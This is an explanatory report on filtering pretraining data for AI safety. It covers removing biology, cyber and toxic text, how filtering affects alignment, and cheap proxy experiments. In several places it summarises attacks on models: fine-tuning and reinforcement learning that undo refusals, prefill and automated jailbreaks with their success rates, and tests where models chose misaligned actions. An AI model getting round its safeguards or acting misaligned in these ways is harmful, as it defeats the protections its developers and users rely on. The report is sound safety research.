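The tests differed too. EleutherAI's models answered factual questions directly, without the later training that teaches a model to reason at length. OpenAI ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting, and its biology tests included finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. A model that reasons well may be able to work out some answers from general biology, so removing specialised papers would weaken it less. This is a serious possibility for current models, and EleutherAI's experiment can't rule it out. EleutherAI's unfiltered model was weak even for its size, scoring 52.8% on WMDP-Bio, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4%.

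OpenAI also considered a stronger attacker, with technical expertise and a computing budget that could reach millions of dollars. To simulate one, it trained gpt-oss by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and let the model browse the web. The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. Trying the same attack on one of EleutherAI's strongly filtered models would be a more demanding test than fine-tuning on papers.

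### Larger models and other subjects

No published experiment appears to have repeated *Deep Ignorance* with a larger language model, so the best evidence about scale comes from smaller ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters without medical text. For their largest models, filtering caused a compute slowdown of about 7,000, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

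This figure comes from filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which can remove the medical passages from a page about a hospital's finances and leave the rest. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of large models. But it measures how little medicine a model learns from the remaining text, not how hard it is to teach the model medicine afterwards.

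Filtering is already common for models trained on biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it the safeguard of choice for these models. The developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. There is less public evidence on chemical weapons. Most of it comes from Anthropic's combined CBRN filter, whose effect on chemistry alone is hard to separate.

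The most prominent case in cybersecurity is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model with far more parameters than any in the research literature on filtering. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, reduced the model's hacking ability before releasing its weights. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting, adds that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training corpus and the tasks used for reinforcement learning. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

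The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still passed most of the test and did better than its predecessor. Moonshot at least compared two versions of one model, which OpenAI did not. But Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), a newsletter article, describes the model as a post-trained successor to Kimi K3, built on the same 2.8-trillion-parameter base. If so, Moonshot made its cuts after the main pretraining run, when the model had already learned whatever K3's corpus contained about hacking.

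## Can removing toxic text make a model harder to align?

A model trained without abusive web pages can still write abuse, since it can learn rudeness from almost any text. Unlike weapons knowledge, toxicity is a manner of writing, and a model may need to recognise it to avoid it. In one experiment, a model trained on clean text was less toxic after pretraining than a model trained partly on posts from the forum 4chan, but more toxic after post-training.

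### Producing toxicity and recognising it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how filtering affects both abilities. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. To filter for toxicity, they scored each document from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API, a classifier for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. They removed documents that scored above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

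Each model was given prompts likely to elicit toxic text, and its continuations were scored for toxicity. Each was also fine-tuned on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, then tested on how well it recognised toxicity in new ones. The most heavily filtered models were the least likely to produce toxic text but the worst at recognising it. The inverse filter gave the best recognition on every dataset.

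Filtering also affected tasks unrelated to toxicity. On C4, the strictest threshold kept 61% of the data and lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues point out that some of this loss may come from having less data. The kind of text removed seems to matter too, since the inverse filter removed 8% of the data and raised performance by 1.7%, while a threshold of 0.9 removed only 5% and lowered it by 0.7%.

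Filters aimed at other properties can also change toxicity. Removing low-quality documents made the models more likely to produce toxic text, possibly in part because books scored high on both quality and toxicity. The bias found in the audit of four filters for toxic and sexual content also seems to be common. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested filtering strategies from a survey of 55 technical reports and found that they left groups vulnerable to discrimination even more under-represented.

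### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic training data makes a model easier to detoxify later. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few limits on what people post. They raised 4chan's share of the corpus from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and the whole corpus ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each share, with different random seeds.

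They tested the models on 3,000 prompts from each of the Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts datasets, and used the Perspective API to rate the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. They repeated the test after two common kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

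| Stage | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 31.2 | 46.1 | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 | 38.9 | 27.5 |

DPO barely changed the clean model but made the 4chan model much less toxic. The two models predicted ordinary web text about equally well afterwards, with losses of 2.71 and 2.73, so the 4chan model's drop in toxicity did not come from a loss of general ability. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up 20% of the training data. The score on Real Toxicity Prompts after DPO then rose to 16.0, still well below the clean model's.

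The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model represents more features than its internal state has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If *v*<sub>i</sub> is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of feature *i*, its entanglement is

*E*<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |*v*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub>|.

An entanglement of 0 means a feature is separate from all the others, and 1 means it shares its direction with another feature. When toxicity is heavily entangled, suppressing it also disturbs another feature. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

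The test for a similar effect in Olmo-1B used simple classifiers trained to detect toxicity from the model's internal activity. Their average accuracy was about one point higher when 4chan made up 25% of the pretraining data than when it was absent. This is consistent with entanglement, but it is weak evidence that entanglement caused the large difference after DPO.

The experiment also differs from the choice most developers face, because skipping the toxicity filter does not produce a corpus that is one-tenth 4chan. The best share of toxic text for a small model may be wrong for a large one, and Li, Chen and colleagues advise developers to find the share by experiment.

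The 4chan model also wasn't clearly better at resisting jailbreaks. On 200 harmful requests, an automated attack succeeded 82% of the time against it and 80% against the clean model. When the researchers suppressed toxicity by strongly altering the models' internal activity, the rates fell to 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean model, but with 200 requests that difference could easily be due to chance.

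### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

A developer can expose a model to harmful subjects without training it on raw toxic text. *Safety Pretraining* used a language model to rewrite web documents that scored 1 to 3 on a harm scale of 0 to 5. For example, the model turned a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The researchers used documents that scored 4 or 5 to generate conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then articles explaining why such requests are wrong.

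They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this material and gave each the same safety training. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so they then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
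| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusals also added | 25.1% |
| With moral education also added | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Tagging harmful text during pretraining, and using the tags to steer the model away from harmful continuations, brought the rate down to 8.4%. But most of these gains came from adding material, so they don't show that a developer has to keep the original harmful documents in any form. *Alignment Pretraining* also relies on adding synthetic text, though about AI systems, and does not obviously require a filter.

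Much of the same team later trained models on 600 billion tokens for *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. The model that saw only safe text was the least safe even before post-training, completing harmful prompts most often. With ordinary text generation, the models that started on safe text and saw the rewritten text and refusals later were the safest. The safe-only model also scored 6.0% on TriviaQA, a test of general facts, compared with 12.7% for the model that saw the rewritten text and refusals from the start.

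*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic text before training substantially reduced a model's toxicity, but that stronger rewriting can flatten sarcasm and emotion and make the output more formulaic.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, argue that neither filtering nor rewriting harmful text is enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless text. They built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which a model may explain a drug's side effects but must not name a drug that would cause a given harm. After they filtered out every statement that named a drug for a given harm, an attack that supplies the start of the model's answer still got a forbidden answer 30.6% of the time. When they rewrote those statements as warnings instead, the attack succeeded 43.0% of the time. Removing every mention of a harmful effect nearly eliminated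 forbidden answers, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Their alternative is to insert a "Safe" or "Unsafe" label after every hundred words or so of pretraining text. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this raised recall of unsafe responses from 80.4%, when the labels appeared only in post-training, to 91.2%. The method offers little protection for open-weight models. When the attacker controlled both the fine-tuning and how the model was run, the success rate of harmful fine-tuning rose from 7.0% to 79.5%.

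### Why filtering medical text had the opposite effect

Filtering can also make refusals easier to teach. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford gave refusal training to models pretrained with and without medical tokens. The models pretrained without them refused medical questions twice as often, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions.

Both results may hold because the tasks differ. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect that the material is unfamiliar. To avoid abuse, it has to recognize how someone is using familiar words. Rathi and Radford offer this explanation, and another of their tests supports it. The filtered models distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Filtering out weapons knowledge may therefore make it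 easier to train a model to refuse the whole subject, but harder to train it to distinguish acceptable questions within the subject from unacceptable ones.

### What an automated search would choose

Suppose an agent compares the clean corpus with the one containing 10% 4chan and tests only the pretrained models. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the clean corpus's model scores 15 points lower for toxicity, so the agent will choose that corpus. After DPO, however, the model trained with 4chan data is less than half as toxic as the clean one. Running more trials won't correct the mistake, because the agent is measuring toxicity before DPO instead of after it.

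This problem also occurs outside safety. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a billion-parameter model and fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks such as answering questions. They checked whether measurements taken before fine-tuning could predict which model in each of the 1,225 possible pairs would do better afterward. Predictions based on perplexity were wrong more than 60% of the time, which is worse than chance. Some of the variants had been trained to fill in gaps instead of predicting the next token, which probably made perplexity look worse than it would in a comparison of filters. Still, a classifier that combined five measurements was wrong about a quarter of the time.

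The obvious remedy is to add a short post-training stage to every trial. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, used 100,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 60,000 preference pairs for DPO on a billion-parameter model. If each answer and its prompt come to about 500 tokens, the fine-tuning processes 50 million tokens and DPO 60 million, since each pair contains two answers. DPO also runs a frozen copy of the model for comparison, which adds about a third to its computation. The total is equivalent to training on

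50 million + (4/3 × 60 million) = 130 million tokens.

That is about 0.65% of the 20.1 billion tokens in the smallest 4chan experiment. Each of those pretraining runs took up to 192 GPU-hours (12 hours on 16 GPUs), so post-training would add a little over one GPU-hour. Even if it ran ten times less efficiently, it would add only about 6%. The same post-training would add about 11% to a smaller trial, such as a 61-million-parameter model trained on 1.2 billion tokens, although an agent could use fewer examples.

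The agent should continue past supervised fine-tuning. In the 4chan experiment, the two recipes were only about two points apart at that stage, and most of the difference appeared after DPO. In *Safety Pretraining*, nearly all harmful requests failed right after safety training, regardless of the pretraining data, and differences appeared only after the mathematics fine-tuning.

Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in six models that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the models scored within about a point of one another on refusals, instruction following and general ability. DPO then cut the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the model whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text, but by 24.0 points in the one whose pretraining ended with harmful scenarios and safety critiques of them. The second model also refused more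 harmless requests, so an agent that rewarded refusals alone would overrate it.

Short training runs can also exaggerate an effect. The advantage of finishing on safety text shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the same 500 million tokens followed 4 trillion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion. An agent using short runs could therefore put much of its effort into a choice that hardly matters in a full run.

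Tests on the pretrained model can still save some work if the agent chooses them carefully. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, checking how often the pretrained model completed harmful prompts identified the safe-only recipe as the worst before any post-training. A less useful test was how well a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activity, which toxic data had improved in the 4chan experiment. In the same paper, this separation was clearest when the added material appeared from the start, but the models that saw it later were the safest under ordinary text generation.

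## What does one experiment cost, and what can stand in for it?

Testing a filter at full size takes at least two training runs. Researchers usually estimate the computation in a run, *C*, from the number of parameters *P* and training tokens *D*:

*C* ≈ 6*PD*

For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.86 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which gives

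6 × (6.86 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (5.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

EleutherAI measured about 3.14 × 10<sup>22</sup>, mainly because its software saved memory by repeating some calculations. Its Nvidia H100 GPUs averaged 5.58 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second each, so one run took

(3.14 × 10<sup>22</sup>) / (5.58 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 3,600) ≈ 15,600 H100-hours,

or about five days on 128 GPUs. *Alignment Pretraining* reports about 20,000 H100-hours for each run with models of the same size. The eleven runs needed to compare ten thresholds would occupy EleutherAI's 128 GPUs for eight weeks.

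Commercial models take far more computation to train. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. By the 6*PD* formula, training it took about nine times the computation of a *Deep Ignorance* run. Such a run takes months, and most projects can do only one at full length.

Agents usually work with much smaller experiments. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had an agent search for better ways to select training data. They scored each candidate by training a 125-million-parameter model four times, changing only the random seed. Each run took about ten minutes on one H100, so scoring a candidate took 0.67 H100-hours. One full run uses as much compute as scoring about 23,000 candidates, so a search of 200 candidates uses less than 1% of the compute of a full run.

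Between these extremes, researchers have several cheaper substitutes for a full run. Most of the costs below are rough estimates, made by scaling EleutherAI's figure in proportion to parameters times tokens.

| Substitute | H100-hours | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier test | About 3 to train a classifier | Whether the filter agrees with the labels | What a model learns from the remaining text |
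| Attribution | Varies by method and model | Which documents probably contributed to a behaviour | Reliably, what happens when many documents go at once |
| Small model from scratch | 0.7 (125 million parameters, four runs) to 270 (1.8 billion) | The effect of filtering from the first token | Whether a large model would respond in the same way |
| Continued training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 28 | The effect of adding text late | The effect of never having read a text |
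| Midtraining the same model on 50 billion tokens | 1,400 | The effect of changing the last 9% of the data | The effect of filtering the first 91% |
| Mid-sized run (1.7 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens) | 4,200 | The effect of a filter throughout a long run | Effects that appear only in larger models |

The classifier figure covers training EleutherAI's ModernBERT filter, not applying it. Applying a filter to a whole corpus can take more GPU time than its operation count suggests. EleutherAI's filtering needed less than 1% as many operations as training, but it ran for about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, which is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% as many as a training run. The blocklist search runs on ordinary processors, so the GPUs may have been idle for much of that time. An agent can avoid most of this processing by filtering only the text that each small trial needs.

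### Estimating which documents matter

Attribution methods estimate how much each training document contributed to something a model does. Measuring this exactly requires training the model again without the document. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) did this for a single example, using two runs identical except for one row of one batch. Each further example would need another run, and the measured effect had decayed by the end of training.

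Influence functions avoid retraining by using gradients, which describe how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The influence of document *d* on a question and answer *q* is approximately

influence(*d*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*d*),

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss and *H* describes how the gradients themselves change as the parameters move. The score is high if learning to predict *d* would also make the model better at answering *q*. A developer could compute scores for a set of hazardous questions and remove the documents with the highest ones.

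These estimates predict the results of retraining rather poorly. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) retrained a 50-million-parameter model on many subsets of a 10-billion-token pool and compared each method's ranking of the subsets with the actual ranking. Two established methods, TracIn and TRAK, had average rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. GRASP reached 0.36 by accounting for overlap between documents, whereas the older methods add up the documents' scores. It also took 0.27 days to prepare, compared with 2.2 days for the other two. But 0.36 is still too low for GRASP to replace training when the candidate filters are similar.

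Repetition causes a more specific problem for safety. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents taught each one. The attribution method TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but fewer than 10% when 50 documents did. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Hazardous knowledge that appears in many papers would be hard to remove with such methods.

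The usual training loss is part of the cause. Its gradient contains a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct token, and this factor is close to zero for a fact the model knows well. Removing it and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. Keyword search also did well throughout, probably helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts. But in the *GRASP* experiment, its correlation with the retraining results was only 0.05, so finding documents that state a fact is a different task from predicting how a set of documents affects a model.

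Attribution has produced better results for toxicity. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), discussed in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), used influence scores from a 160-million-parameter model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores failed to distinguish toxic passages from common function words and stray tokens in harmless documents. *IF-GUIDE* corrected for this and penalised the model during training for predicting about 2% of the tokens, and toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. The tokens chosen with the small model also worked for models of up to a billion parameters.

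That is good evidence that a small model can locate toxic text for a larger one. However, every model trained on the same slice of web text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would find the right tokens in a new corpus. Matlin and colleagues point out that nobody has compared it with a lightweight token classifier while counting the compute used for the influence scores. In *Concept Influence* (2026), which filtered post-training data, simpler methods gave comparable results with about a tenth of the compute.

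An agent could use attribution to suggest a rule, such as removing a certain kind of laboratory manual, and then test the rule by training a model. Attribution would need a model that has already learned some of the hazardous material, because there is little to explain when a model answers at chance.

### Why an existing checkpoint is a poor place to test removal

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from during or after training. Starting from one saves most of the compute for a run, but if the checkpoint was trained on unfiltered data, its training already included the text that the filter is supposed to remove. Removing that text from the remaining data tests whether the model will stop learning the material or gradually forget it, not whether it would have learned the material if the filter had been in place from the start. Rathi and Radford note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level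 data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

EleutherAI's figures give an idea of how much text a late filter would miss. Its blocklist flagged about 34.5 million pretraining documents and 8.3 million midtraining documents. Filtering only the midtraining data would therefore remove

8.3 / (34.5 + 8.3) ≈ 19%

of the flagged documents, and the model would already have read the other 81%. The midtraining documents may have more effect per document, since they include many scientific papers and come last. Still, a late filter would probably look much weaker than the same filter applied throughout. If it had no effect, the researcher couldn't tell whether the filter was bad or the model already knew the material.

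Checkpoints are more useful if the model has not yet learned the material. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, returned to early checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model, and retrained it on the next stretch of data with some documents replaced. They tested facts that the model had originally learned during that stretch, such as the capital of France. Replacing documents that mentioned both "France" and "Paris" reduced accuracy, but left it 31 to 67 points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Text from before the checkpoint may explain part of the remaining accuracy. Replacing every document that mentioned either term removed the learning completely, but required changing 17% to 44% of the documents.

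This approach needs a very early checkpoint because, by step 3,000, the 7-billion-parameter model had already learned at least 80% of the facts it would learn in its first 30,000 training steps. Nadkarni and colleagues also got different results when they repeated the same stretch of training, so they ran each condition three to five times. An agent that ran each condition once could mistake this variation for an effect of the filter.

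EleutherAI did not train a model with filtering only in midtraining, so its results can't show how much this shortcut underestimates a filter's effect. It did release the unfiltered checkpoint from just before midtraining. Someone could run the missing experiment from that checkpoint in about 1,400 H100-hours and compare the result with the models filtered throughout training.

A researcher could also take the filtered checkpoint that EleutherAI released and train it further on the documents that a weaker filter would have let through. Because the model was trained on little of this material, the researcher can measure the effect of adding the documents rather than removing them. This might exaggerate their harm, since text added late in training can have an unusually large effect.

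### Why the shortcut works better for adding text

When researchers add newly written text to an existing model's training, the model can't have read that text before. If they also continue training a copy of the model without the text, they can attribute most of the difference between the two models to the new text.

Developers already choose midtraining data this way. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes "microanneals", short midtraining runs that mix a small source of mathematical text with a similar amount of general text. Nineteen of them used 130 billion tokens in total, less than three full midtraining runs of 50 billion tokens each. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers tested individual sources on 5 to 10 billion tokens, then tested promising combinations in 100-billion-token runs to check whether sources that help separately still help when combined.

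*Alignment Pretraining* compared adding synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems throughout training with adding them during 1 billion extra tokens at the end. After post-training, the model that saw them throughout chose the misaligned action in 13.2% of test scenarios, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them at the end. The late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text, and its extra training took roughly 28 H100-hours. For this kind of text, an agent could try many versions on one checkpoint and expect the results to be a fairly good guide to the full run.

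The match was worse for text about misaligned AIs. When the researchers added it throughout training, the post-trained model was less misaligned than the baseline. Adding it late could instead make the model more misaligned, even after post-training. An agent using only the shortcut might get the direction of the effect wrong. The researchers did not repeat their runs with different seeds because of the cost, so some of these differences may be noise.

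Timing also mattered in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. TriviaQA scores were 12.7% when the rewritten text and refusals were included from the start, 10.0% when they were added after 20% of training, and 5.8% when they were added after 60%, about the same as never adding them. The last 40% of training still contained 240 billion tokens, far more than a typical continued-training experiment uses.

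### Training from scratch on a smaller budget

Training a small model from scratch avoids the checkpoint problem because the filter can apply from the first token. At the common ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, Rathi and Radford's smallest model, with 61 million parameters, would take about 0.3 H100-hours to train, and their largest about 270. This makes it practical to compare many filters, provided that small models rank them in the same order as large ones. Researchers have studied at length whether they do, and *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs.

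A developer can also train the full-size model for only part of the planned run. *No Second Run* stopped one pilot at 1 trillion tokens and another at 3 trillion, which together used about a third as many tokens as the main run. It used the pilots to find faults and didn't try to extrapolate their scores. After 1 trillion tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. But both the data and the training settings changed between runs, so these scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the data. To measure a filter's effect, a developer would have to change only the filter between two such pilots.

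## Do small models rank training data the way large models do?

Most studies comparing how small and large models rank training data measure general quality, meaning how well a model predicts ordinary text and answers ordinary questions. Small models usually rank datasets in roughly the same order as large models, but they often miss the best one, and some rankings reverse as models grow. The main studies did not measure hazardous knowledge or toxicity, so their results apply to safety filters only by analogy.

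### Decision accuracy and rank correlation

In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to search for good recipes for selecting fine-tuning data, then tried seven of them on a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Recipe | Score, small model | Rank | Score, large model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42.23 | 1 | 51.90 | 2 |
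| B | 41.96 | 2 | 51.92 | 1 |
| C | 39.06 | 3 | 49.22 | 5 |
| D | 36.29 | 4 | 51.76 | 3 |
| E | 34.79 | 5 | 50.33 | 4 |
| F | 25.90 | 6 | 39.47 | 7 |
| G | 25.74 | 7 | 44.54 | 6 |

Decision accuracy is the share of recipe pairs that the small model puts in the same order as the large one. Seven recipes make 21 pairs. The small model gets four of them wrong (A and B, C and D, C and E, F and G), so its decision accuracy is 17/21, or 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

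Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference *d* between each recipe's two ranks. For *n* recipes it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 10) / (7 × 48) ≈ 0.82.

The scale runs from −1, for a reversed order, to 1, for a perfect match.

Neither number measures regret, which is how many points a developer loses by choosing the wrong recipe. A developer who relied on the small model would choose recipe A and lose 0.02 points compared with B, which hardly matters. But if the choice were only between F and G, the developer would pick F and lose about five points.

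### Twenty-five corpora at fourteen sizes

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 corpora. Some were well-known public collections of web text, such as C4 and RefinedWeb. Others were variants that left out one source, mixed two collections or applied a stricter quality filter. The project trained 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each corpus with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. This took about 820,000 H100-hours, roughly the same compute as 53 of EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* runs.

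They scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests and treated the average ranking at 1 billion parameters as the right answer. The ranking at 150 million parameters put about 80% of pairs in the right order. With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, so it got about 60 wrong. Using the figures for parameters and training tokens, one of these small runs takes

(152 million × 15 billion) / (1,177 million × 100 billion) ≈ 1.9%

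of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. A developer could therefore try all 25 corpora for about half the cost of one large run.

Ranking at a single size can't reveal that one corpus will overtake another as models grow. Scaling laws are meant to solve this problem. The researcher trains models of several sizes on each corpus and extrapolates the trend. In the basic version, the first step predicts the loss *L* from the compute *C*, and the second predicts test accuracy from the loss:

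*L*(*C*) = *A* / *C*<sup>α</sup> + *E*

accuracy(*L*) = *a* / (1 + e<sup>−*k*(*L* − *L*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>) + *b*

The remaining letters are constants that the researcher fits to the small runs. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one model size. The most accurate version missed the true scores by 2.6 percentage points on average, which is probably more than the difference in scores between many pairs of corpora. Trends for different corpora often appeared to cross, but it was hard to tell real crossings from noise.

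Decision accuracy also depended heavily on the test. Tiny models could predict results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but models smaller than the target could barely predict results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A test works well if the differences between the corpora's scores are large compared with the variation between random seeds. Suppose that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, and that the small model agrees with the large one apart from this noise. If two corpora truly differ by 1.2 points, a single run of each gives the right order about 80% of the time. If they differ by only 0.3 points, the chance is 58%, and averaging four runs of each raises it to 66%.

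### Getting more information from a small model

A model's test accuracy changes only when the right answer overtakes the wrong ones. If better data raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 15% while a wrong answer stays at 30%, the model has improved but its accuracy is the same. Magnusson and colleagues therefore scored small models by the probability they gave to the right answer. This made several benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and two programming tests, more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the large target model's compute, about enough to train a 10-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens. On the programming tests, the small models' accuracy had been almost useless for prediction. Scoring by probability did not help with two mathematics tests, and plain accuracy tended to become the better predictor as the small models approached the size of the target.

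Later work has reduced the compute further. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) reports a method that ranks corpora for a target model with about 1 billion parameters as accurately as the best alternative while using 100 to 733 times less compute. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran the DataDecide models on worked solutions written by Llama 3.3 70B, which a small model can often predict token by token even when it could not have written them. At each position, they checked whether the actual next token was among the small model's five most likely predictions, and they gave common tokens more weight.

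This score put more than 85% of pairs in the right order using a 4-million-parameter model, which took about 0.001% of the target model's compute. Ranking by test accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do equally well. The score's result is probably somewhat optimistic, because Patel and colleagues chose it from a library of 80 after seeing how each performed on these corpora. They found that no single score was best for every purpose. An agent could search for a similar score for safety, but it would need some large models with known results to check its choice against.

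### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Magnusson and colleagues chose training settings by model size, so models of the same size used the same settings on every corpus. A developer normally adjusts the settings to suit the chosen data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* therefore compares small models with large ones tuned separately for each of 23 data recipes. The small models had 70 to 125 million parameters, and the main large models had 774 million and 1 billion.

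The most important setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model's parameters. The researchers trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and on a version of it with more of the repetitive text removed. DCLM produced the better model at one ordinary learning rate but the worse one at a slightly higher rate, so two teams with equally reasonable settings could have recommended different data.

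The explanation comes from looking at a single training step. Let *g* be the gradient on the training data, *g*<sub>val</sub> the gradient on the validation text used for scoring, and η the learning rate. The change in the validation loss is approximately

Δ*L* ≈ −η(*g*<sub>val</sub> · *g*) + (η²/2) *g*<sup>T</sup>*Hg*.

The first-order term, −η(*g*<sub>val</sub> · *g*), measures how well the step lines up with the direction that improves predictions on the validation text. It is large when the model would learn similar things from the training and validation texts. The second-order term accounts for the possibility that a step in a good direction goes too far. Its *H* is the same quantity as in influence functions, but computed for the validation loss. Because this term contains η², cutting the learning rate tenfold makes it 100 times smaller, while the first-order term becomes only ten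 times smaller.

Suppose recipe A has an alignment (*g*<sub>val</sub> · *g*) of 1.0 and a curvature (*g*<sup>T</sup>*Hg*) of 10, while recipe B has 0.8 and 4.

| Learning rate | Change in loss, recipe A | Change in loss, recipe B | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0100 + 0.0005 = −0.0095 | −0.0080 + 0.0002 = −0.0078 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.100 + 0.050 = −0.050 | −0.080 + 0.020 = −0.060 | B |

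The proposed remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate of about 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup>, instead of a typical 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> or more. At ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation with the tuned large models was below 0.75. At very low rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three families of small model tested, and above 0.95 when a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model predicted the ranking for the 1-billion-parameter target. If the scores followed a bell curve, small models would put about 78% of pairs in the right order at a correlation of 0.75, and about 90% at 0.95.

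The researchers also tested this explanation directly by adding up the first-order terms over the first 2,000 training steps and comparing the totals for a small and a large model. At low learning rates, the correlation across recipes was above 0.98. At higher rates, the small model's loss had a correlation below 0.4 with the large model's ranking, but the correlation for its first-order total was still about 0.88. This is good evidence that the second-order effects cause much of the disagreement.

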